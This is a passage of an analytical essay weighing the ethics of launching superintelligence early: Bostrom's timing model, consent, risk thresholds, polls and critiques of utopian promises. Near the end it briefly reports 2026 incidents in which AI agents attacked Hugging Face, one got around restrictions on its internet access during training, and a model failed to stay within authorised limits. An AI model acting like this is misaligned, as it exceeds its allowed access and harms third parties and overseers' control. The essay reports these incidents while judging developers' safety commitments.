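Age hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years of life and every year counts equally, because all three should then accept almost any risk. Age matters a lot if the gain is smaller or distant years count for less. With a 3% discount, a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a terrible one for the 20-year-old.

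They disagree even more about timing. Bostrom assumes that success would give everyone the yearly risk of death that a healthy 20-year-old already has, so launching this year instead of next year does nothing for her lifespan. She has a reason to wait until she is old enough for ordinary death to be a serious danger. If the catastrophe probability starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for her is about 25 years away, when the risk will be about 1.5%. The best date for the 80-year-old is today. If the risk starts at 50%, their best waits are about 29 years and three years. (These are new calculations from Bostrom's timing rule, with a death rate of 5% at eighty that halves for every eight years younger.)

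A gravely ill person, whom the surgery analogy seems to fit best, may die before any treatment reaches her. If treatments came five years after a launch, the fast end of Amodei's forecast, someone with a constant risk of death and a life expectancy of one year would have less than a 1% chance of living to receive them. With a 3% discount, this delay lowers her tolerable risk from 97% to 16%, almost the same as the healthy 20-year-old's. The 80-year-old's tolerable risk falls only to about two-thirds.

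### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one.

Giving priority to the worse off is separate from the diminishing value of extra life-years. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but a prioritarian would favour giving it to the poor person even if both would benefit equally.

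Suppose a group has two healthy 20-year-olds and one 80-year-old, and waiting a year would lower the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. Waiting raises each young person's chance of living to see a successful launch by 1.9 percentage points. It lowers the old person's chance by 2.1 points, because she has a one-in-twenty chance of dying during the year. The group should wait if all three count equally, but launch if the old person counts double. Doubling the weight of people over eighty would matter much less in the world as a whole, because they make up only about one person in fifty.

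The argument also depends on who counts as worse off, since people can be unlucky in having few years left or in having lived few years so far. Bostrom doubts that having lived fewer years strengthens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim to the drug doesn't seem stronger.

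Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, these are probably shortest for people now around eighty, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. On this measure, the old still get more weight than the young. He is unsure about poor countries, where many children die early.

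The "full cup" view, on which living much beyond seventy adds little, instead makes the best launch date later. On this view, a 20-year-old who might never have a full life is worse off than an 80-year-old who has already had one. The young also have the most to lose from a failed launch.

The "fair innings" view, associated with the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams, has a similar effect for a different reason. It holds that people who have not yet reached a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to medical help than people who have, because they have not yet had their fair share of life. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too. A supporter of fair innings can therefore agree that centuries of extra life would be valuable and still refuse to endanger a 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70 so that an 80-year-old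 can have those centuries.

The prioritarian argument has a further problem. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without AI, but a failed launch would create victims much worse off than today's 80-year-olds, such as children who died at five. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out, instead of at people's prospects beforehand, would give these children the most weight and might favour a later launch. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right.

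### Who would receive the treatments

Bostrom points out that the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves this question outside his paper, even though his claim about the poor depends on the answer. He argues that poor people can on average expect to die sooner than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. That gives them more to gain only if the treatments reach them. With a 3% discount, a one-in-ten chance of treatment would cut an average person's tolerable risk from 44% to about 7%. Poor people who expected to be left out would have a stronger reason than the rich to oppose the launch.

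HIV treatment is a discouraging precedent. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were getting them. Cheap generics and foreign aid later brought the drugs to millions of people, but too late for many others. Superintelligence might make treatments very cheap to produce, but that would not be enough by itself, because patents often keep a drug's price far above the cost of making it.

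Old people face a biological obstacle as well. If treatments stopped ageing without reversing it, the 80-year-old could expect about twenty more years instead of nine, and her tolerable risk without discounting would be 55%. The 20-year-old would keep her youthful death rate and get the full 1,400 years, so her limit would still be 96%. The young would then have the stronger reason to gamble. (With a 3% discount the old still would, with limits of 37% and 15%.)

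### Whether anyone can consent for everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström asks whether the medical rule of informed consent could apply to a technology that endangers everybody. He thinks it is, at first sight, immoral for Altman to risk other people's lives without their agreement. But if everyone had a veto, a single refusal would block the project, and the same rule would have prevented most of the technological progress that made people rich. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything weaker than a veto for each person is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

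Häggström therefore gives up the individual veto and asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he observes that no country has held such an election. He thinks companies would need this consent even if they could avoid a catastrophe, because success would upend work and most of society. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

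A national election would not meet that standard. American voters could authorise the companies based in their country, but they make up only about 4% of the people at risk. A worldwide majority would be fairer, but nobody has held a world vote and billions of people live under governments that don't allow free elections, so the requirement would work much like a ban for the foreseeable future. Even a 60% majority in such a vote would leave more than three billion people exposed to a risk they had rejected.

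A patient who agrees to surgery avoids this problem because he risks only his own life, and other patients can still refuse. When readers raised this point, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the tradeoffs could inform it. That reply works for a single patient, but deploying AI would expose eight billion people with different interests to the same risk at the same time, whether or not they agreed.

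Many of the people at risk couldn't consent at all. More than two billion are children, and doctors who treat a child normally need a parent to decide in the child's interest. In Bostrom's basic timing model, deciding about AI in a child's interest would usually mean waiting. Doctors can operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency without consent, but only because they can't ask. That exception doesn't fit most adults in the case of AI, because governments could ask them.

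It is also hard to tell when consent is informed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people at Harvard answered the same questions before and after an hour of talk and discussion in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study, and a different speaker might have moved the audience the other way. If an hour can change people's estimates this much, the result of a vote could depend heavily on whom the voters had heard last.

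### When people may endanger others without asking

People endanger each other all the time without asking. The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we may run someone over on the way to work or give someone flu by talking to them. He concludes that the mere possibility of killing others can't settle the argument, so people who oppose advanced AI on this ground have to discuss the size of the risk. Moral philosophers have tried to explain why it is permissible to drive but not to play Russian roulette on a stranger.

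Robert Nozick asks in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people who have a right not to be killed also have a right not to face a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Forbidding every such risk would forbid nearly everything. One solution is to allow risky acts as long as the people who do them compensate anyone they harm. Nozick saw that this has limits, since nobody can compensate the dead and people would live in fear of the harm. It fails completely if deploying an AI kills everyone, because nobody would be left to give or receive compensation.

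Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. He thinks others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people both endanger others and benefit from the roads. With AI, a few companies create nearly all the danger, so passing depends on whether everyone else shares in the benefits. An enforceable promise of medical treatment for everyone would bring an AI launch closer to passing.

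The philosopher Johann Frick defends a version of contractualism, the theory that an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he judges a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the result. He imagines a deadly virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick favours the second, although about a thousand children will probably die, because it gives every child better prospects.

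A launch that improved everyone's prospects would pass the same test without anyone's actual consent. But at a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, launching instead of never launching would lower the healthy 20-year-old's prospects by the equivalent of 1.6 years of life, while raising the 80-year-old's by about 18. Contractualists usually side with the person who has the strongest complaint, and here that is the 80-year-old, who would object to never launching. Frick's theory could therefore support a launch that most people would vote against. It also gives no weight to people who would never exist because of extinction, since they can't complain.

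Regulators impose risks without unanimous consent too, but they set strict limits. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the UK's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. A launch at Aaronson's limit of 2% would expose everyone in one day to about as much risk as living with that maximum for 200 years. Defenders can answer that a power station offers nobody a chance to escape ageing, so people might reasonably accept more risk from AI.

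A limit on each person's risk also ignores how many people a failed launch could kill at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Road accidents and a launch could give each person the same chance of dying, but only the launch could kill everyone together. The paper argues that a society has to agree on what risks it will tolerate for what benefits before anyone can call a technology safe enough, and that AI policy has mostly skipped this step.

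### The deaths a ban would cause

Defenders of deployment can argue that people haven't all consented to a ban either. A ban would deny the 80-year-old a treatment that might save her, and she hasn't agreed to that. If nobody may impose a risk of death without consent, they argue, a ban is as hard to justify as deployment.

Many people would answer that a failed launch kills people, while a ban only lets them die of existing causes. "Letting die" is a good description of what a company does when it decides not to build AI, but it is less accurate for a government that stops someone else from building it. Holding back a willing rescuer is much closer to killing a drowning man than failing to swim out to him is.

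Whether it is wrong to hold the rescuer back depends on what the rescue involves. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people who finds someone trapped on the road ahead. The driver may not run over the trapped person to reach the five. A passenger who grabbed the steering wheel to prevent this would not wrong the five, because they had no right to a rescue that required killing someone. Similarly, a government that stops a dangerous launch protects people who never agreed to the danger, and the 80-year-old has no right to a treatment that can be obtained only by risking everyone's life.

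The comparison is imperfect because the person on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas everyone endangered by a launch might also benefit from it. At a low enough risk, even the 20-year-old would be better off with a launch. The distinction between killing and letting die also can't rule out every risk, however small. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur from ordinary causes in seventy minutes. Blocking cures for ageing to avoid a risk that small would be very hard to defend.

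One can take the distinction between killing and letting die seriously, without making it absolute, by giving killing extra weight. For someone who thinks killing is ten times as bad as letting die, a year's delay would break even by lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.8. This weighting justifies waiting longer, but not indefinitely.

### What people say they would accept

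A survey of 933 Australians offers some support for Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for a much longer life. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of them would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the twenty years alone would justify a 33% risk. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

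Noetel reports that 80% of the respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the ten-year delay would save about 370 million expected lives. But about 620 million people would die during the delay, and an immediate launch at a 5% risk might have saved about 590 million of them. Counting only people now alive, the ten-year delay that most respondents supported would be the worse option.

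They may have been thinking of future generations, or they may doubt that AI would prevent those deaths. They may also have overlooked the deaths, because the question as Noetel describes it does not mention that people die during a delay. Mentioning this might well reduce the 80%. Australians also live longer and are richer than most people, so by Bostrom's reasoning they have more to lose from a launch. Asking the same questions in poorer countries, and comparing the answers of old and young people, would show whether those with less to lose are more willing to take the risk.

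Other polls measure how dangerous people think AI is, rather than how much danger they would accept. Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 Australian adults by text message on 2–4 October 2025, and one in four thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades. This result doesn't show whether those respondents thought the benefits were worth the risk, or whether the others would accept even a 1% risk.

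*Taking control* (2023) reports a 2023 YouGov poll of the British electorate in which 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Control AI, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned the poll. The result shows broad opposition to superhuman AI in one rich country in 2023, but not whether people would change their minds if the AI were safer or could cure their illnesses.

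American polls have asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, in which 70% agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which only about 40% did. Agreeing with that statement doesn't commit anyone to opposing a launch, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it.

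## Whether promises of utopia excuse recklessness

People who answer polls about AI risk get their idea of what the technology could bring largely from AI developers and their admirers. Critics think the promises of these developers and admirers make a reckless gamble look responsible. They make four independent charges.

1. The benefits are invented or inflated. The science journalist Adam Becker argues this in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). So does AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025).
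2. The people who weigh the benefits against the risks profit from the answer. Becker says this about technology billionaires, and Häggström suspects Amodei of similar bias.
3. A vast imagined good can justify any harm in the present. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres press this charge in a 2024 paper on a group of ideologies they call "TESCREAL".
4. Philosophers publish careful models with disclaimers, and people then use the conclusions as slogans. Häggström and several readers of the forum version say this about Bostrom's paper.

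These critics disagree about the risk of extinction. AI Now treats warnings about it as part of the hype, because such warnings make flawed products look all-powerful. Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He also thinks the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if somebody builds an aligned superintelligence, so he rejects the charge that the benefits are invented. Between these positions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think extreme hopes and fears about superintelligence both get in the way of governing AI.

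### Whether the benefits are invented

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because it is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other goal. Climate change is the main example. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has argued that people aren't set up to solve it together, so the world should build more data centres and let AGI solve it. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker says Altman has proposed building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would fix the climate. Becker likens this to asking for three wishes, and replies that people already have most of the technology they need and that the real obstacle is political. A superintelligence could remove that obstacle only by taking over the world.

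Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* groups Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all diseases in five to ten years with other promises of utopia. But disease is a harder case for the critics, because politics explains why many children die of curable illnesses but not why people die of Alzheimer's, which nobody knows how to cure. AI Now complains that believers in AGI never say how it would solve the problems they mention. Amodei does say how it might speed up medicine, although the evidence so far supports only faster early drug discovery.

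AI Now also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That was before AI agents could search viral DNA for new enzyme systems or break into another company's computers, so the researchers might answer differently today. They might also have expected other methods to succeed. AI Now's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s in the hope of general advances in AI. The initiative's failure is a good reason to distrust confident schedules, but it is weak evidence about what is possible now.

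Doubting that superintelligence is possible also weakens the case for launching less than it might seem to. Suppose a launch has only a 1% chance of producing a superintelligence and otherwise changes nothing. The other 99% of cases bring neither cures nor extinction, so the doubt reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion. The tolerable risk, measured for a launch that does produce a superintelligence, therefore stays the same.

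The expected benefit shrinks as superintelligence becomes less likely to result. In Bostrom's model, with a 3% discount rate and a 20% probability of catastrophe, launching instead of never launching is worth about 7.9 discounted years to the average person if superintelligence is certain to result. If the chance is only 1%, the launch is worth about four weeks. These figures are new calculations from his formulas. Any harm that companies do while trying to build superintelligence then matters much more, because people suffer it whether or not the attempt succeeds.

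Some people may not want the main benefit. One reader of Bostrom's forum version pointed out that many religious or socially conservative people find biological immortality repellent, and that stories from Gilgamesh to Frankenstein warn against such ambitions. These people would still be exposed to the risk even if they refused the treatments.

### The TESCREAL argument

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of paradise, and that they motivate the race to build AGI. They trace this vision to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who first developed transhumanist ideas.

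According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the pursuit of utopia is already doing harm. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can properly test which uses are safe. Training it takes enormous resources, and the environmental damage falls mostly on marginalised groups. In the abstract, reproduced on a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they accuse the movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability". A company that says it is protecting humanity from a future AI can distract people from what its current AI is doing to workers and users.

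Torres, a former longtermist, said at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That is a fair comparison of Andreessen with Yudkowsky, but it doesn't fit Bostrom, who would still launch AGI at a probability of extinction that most people who fear AI consider intolerable. His disagreement with them is largely about how much risk the benefits justify.

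Other writers think the TESCREAL label groups together people who have too little in common. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to an earlier essay by Torres, objects that much of Torres's criticism applies to technological utopianism and not to longtermism in general. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) share some of the critics' doubts about AGI but warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres themselves accept that many people working on AGI don't hold TESCREAL views.

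Even if the history is correct, it doesn't show that a treatment for ageing would fail or that *p* is high. It may be a reason to check whose lives the promised future would improve. The complaint about untestable systems is more useful, because it is equally serious whether or not transhumanism influenced anyone involved.

### What a motive can show

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why someone holds it. Becker makes one when he says that Silicon Valley's ideas offer "moral absolution" and convince billionaires that their own interests and humanity's are in "happy alignment". Häggström thinks Amodei has strong motives to press ahead, probably glory more than money, and notes that intelligence doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning.

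Someone's motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. Suppose a surgeon who is paid per operation tells a patient that he needs one. The surgeon's fee hardly matters if a second doctor can read the scan, but if nobody else can, the patient should give the surgeon's word less weight.

Suppose someone thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent expert would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it were dangerous, so the expert's assurance would raise the probability that it is safe from 50% to 90%. A developer with a fortune at stake would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, so the developer's assurance would raise the probability only to about 54%. The developer's stake makes the assurance much weaker evidence of safety, but doesn't make it evidence of danger.

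If the same developer calls the system dangerous, the probability of danger rises to 80%, because people seldom say things that harm their own business without good reason. AI Now disputes that such warnings harm the business, arguing that talk of existential risk makes the products seem powerful, which attracts customers and investors and encourages an arms race with China. If AI Now is right, listeners should discount developers' warnings as well as their reassurances.

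Andreessen makes a similar accusation against advocates of AI regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he compares them to the "Baptists and bootleggers" who supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought drink was harmful, while the bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. He thinks established AI companies would profit from rules that kept out new competitors, and that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers because they earn salaries or grants for spreading alarm.

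He has a point, but his own firm invests in AI, so his argument applies to him too. The motives don't all cancel out, though, because a researcher's salary and a founder's billions are very different incentives, and some claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can check Bostrom's mathematics, and one reader found an error in a table, so Bostrom's motives hardly matter there. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check Amodei's claim that daily experience with AI shows how often neat theories about it fail, or the evidence that the company redacted from METR's report, so motive is a good reason to trust those claims less.

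Motives also explain some disagreements poorly. Häggström would benefit from a cure for ageing as much as most people his age, yet he finds the case for hurrying abhorrent.

### A good large enough to excuse anything

In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Häggström wrote in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this claim literally. A government that did so could justify killing 99 million people to lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million.

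Gebru heard a version of this reasoning more than ten years ago. Someone from the effective altruism movement told her that preventing a hostile superintelligence, however unlikely, was the most important work in the world because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. It would be hard for any present concern to compete with a cause whose importance depends on an almost unlimited number of imaginary people.

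Both examples use the distant future to argue for more caution about AI, as Bostrom did in 2003. So when the charge is used to object to launching AI early, it doesn't apply to longtermism. It fits some person-affecting arguments better, because centuries of life for eight billion people are also a vast imagined good, and in Bostrom's simplest model they justify a 97% chance of killing everyone.

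One defence against promises of utopia is to cap the value of a longer life. Another is to hold that people have rights, so nobody may harm them just because the total benefit is larger. Torres shows why some such limit is needed with a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, in which either one person is tortured for fifty years or an enormous number of people each briefly get an eyelash in their eye. If one simply adds up the discomfort, the torture is the better choice once the number of people is large enough. People who reject that conclusion can't accept present harms from AI merely because the total benefits exceed the total harms.

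But a promise of utopia can't justify carelessness even if one simply adds up the expected gains and losses. With 1,400 years at stake, each percentage point of *p* takes 14 years off the average person's expected life. Suppose a company could lower *p* from 10% to 9% by testing its system for another month. At today's death rate, deaths during that month would lower the average by less than a year. Skipping the test would therefore lose about fourteen times as much expected life as it saved.

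Doubling the length of life after a successful launch would double both figures and leave the comparison almost unchanged. A greater prize can justify a greater risk if the only alternative is to give up the prize, but it is no reason to take a risk that people could easily remove first.

### From model to slogan

Someone makes a "motte-and-bailey" argument when they make a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, and return to the bold one once the critic has gone. The name comes from a kind of medieval castle that had a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound where people took refuge during an attack (the motte). For Bostrom's paper, the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry to build superintelligence. The modest claim would be that an early launch maximises the expected well-being of people now alive, under certain assumptions.

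Häggström says he is "infuriated" by the motte-and-bailey tactic that Bostrom "sets himself up for". He admits that the exchange in which Bostrom retreats is hypothetical, so he is accusing Bostrom only of preparing the retreat. One reader of the forum version predicted that other people would quote the surgery analogy and "swift to harbor" as general support for acceleration.

Within weeks, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) put "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth" in its headline and introduced the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration". It also called the paper a striking evolution in Bostrom's thinking, although he had set out the person-affecting argument for speed in 2003. The slogan came from Bostrom himself. In his conclusion, he writes that the analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, then offers the slogan to anyone who wants a practical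 upshot.

Critics on the forum also objected to the unconditional surgery analogy, and one thought Bostrom should have stated his most important assumptions at the start. Bostrom asked whether those assumptions could be more prominent than in the title, which includes the phrase "existing people". The critic answered that existing people care about what happens after they die, so readers can't tell from the title that the models leave this out.

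Bostrom replied that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that his papers written from an impersonal perspective did the same for a different view. Another reader defended the choice of subject, saying that many people justify AGI research by its benefits to the living and that it is useful to know what that reasoning implies. A third partly blamed people on social media who share conclusions without the assumptions behind them.

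These are good defences of writing the paper, but not of its wording. Bostrom could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by beginning the abstract with "for someone who counts only people now alive". Häggström also holds him responsible for what he chose to study first. Bostrom had planned to include an impersonal analysis, but wrote in his preface to the forum version that it "might never get done". He can fairly reply that he had already published several papers from that perspective, but a policymaker who reads only the new one won't learn that the earlier papers lead to nearly the opposite advice.

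### Whether limits hold when they are costly

Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives directly, but its actions should give some evidence of whether it is rationalising. A company that sincerely accepts a risk for the sake of the benefits should keep to its own limits even when this is expensive, and should spend money on making the benefits real. If the benefits are only an excuse, the company will probably abandon its limits once they become inconvenient.

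In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its safety policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is roughly what a critic would have predicted. Anthropic can fairly reply that the change follows from Amodei's long-standing argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping while others continue, and that revising a promise openly is better than breaking it. But a limit that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead depends on how close its rivals are rather than how dangerous its system is, and it lapses when the company would lose the most by stopping.

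Events in August and September 2026 suggest the opposite. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) said that the company also kept its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had dropped its pledge, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) said that the company still halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

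On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

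A company that only wanted an excuse would probably not have made all these decisions, so they are evidence against the most cynical view. The shelved release is the best evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after a failure in its own tests. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed actual incidents, and a company whose agents have just attacked another company has reasons to stop that are unrelated to extinction, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

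The August pauses also lasted only weeks, whereas under Bostrom's timing model, with realistic death rates, the best choice can be to wait for years. No company has yet had to decide whether to wait that long. The hardest test of a company's sincerity would be a long pause over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anybody, while a competitor overtook it.

### Whether the money goes to the cures

Altman's $180 million investment in Retro Bio is a point in his favour, since the company works directly on extending life. But according to DAIR, he has named seven trillion dollars as the price of AGI, which is about 39,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Altman invested the $180 million himself, while the seven trillion would come from many investors. He could also argue that AGI is the fastest way to a cure for ageing, so the seven trillion is medical spending too.

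Spending on general AI can't show whether a developer is sincere about medicine, because an insincere developer would spend on it too. Spending on the ordinary research that longer life also requires, such as better biological markers of ageing, would be better evidence. A company that believed it was a few years from ending most deaths would have good reason to fund this work now and to make an enforceable promise that poor patients would get the treatments.

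Developers' reactions to safer alternatives would also help show whether they are using cures as an excuse for building superintelligence. Bostrom has conceded that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would justify a longer wait, which someone using that excuse would have a reason to play down. A company has more to lose than Bostrom by conceding this, because a narrow, safe tool that cured ageing would remove one of the main reasons it gives for building its most dangerous product.
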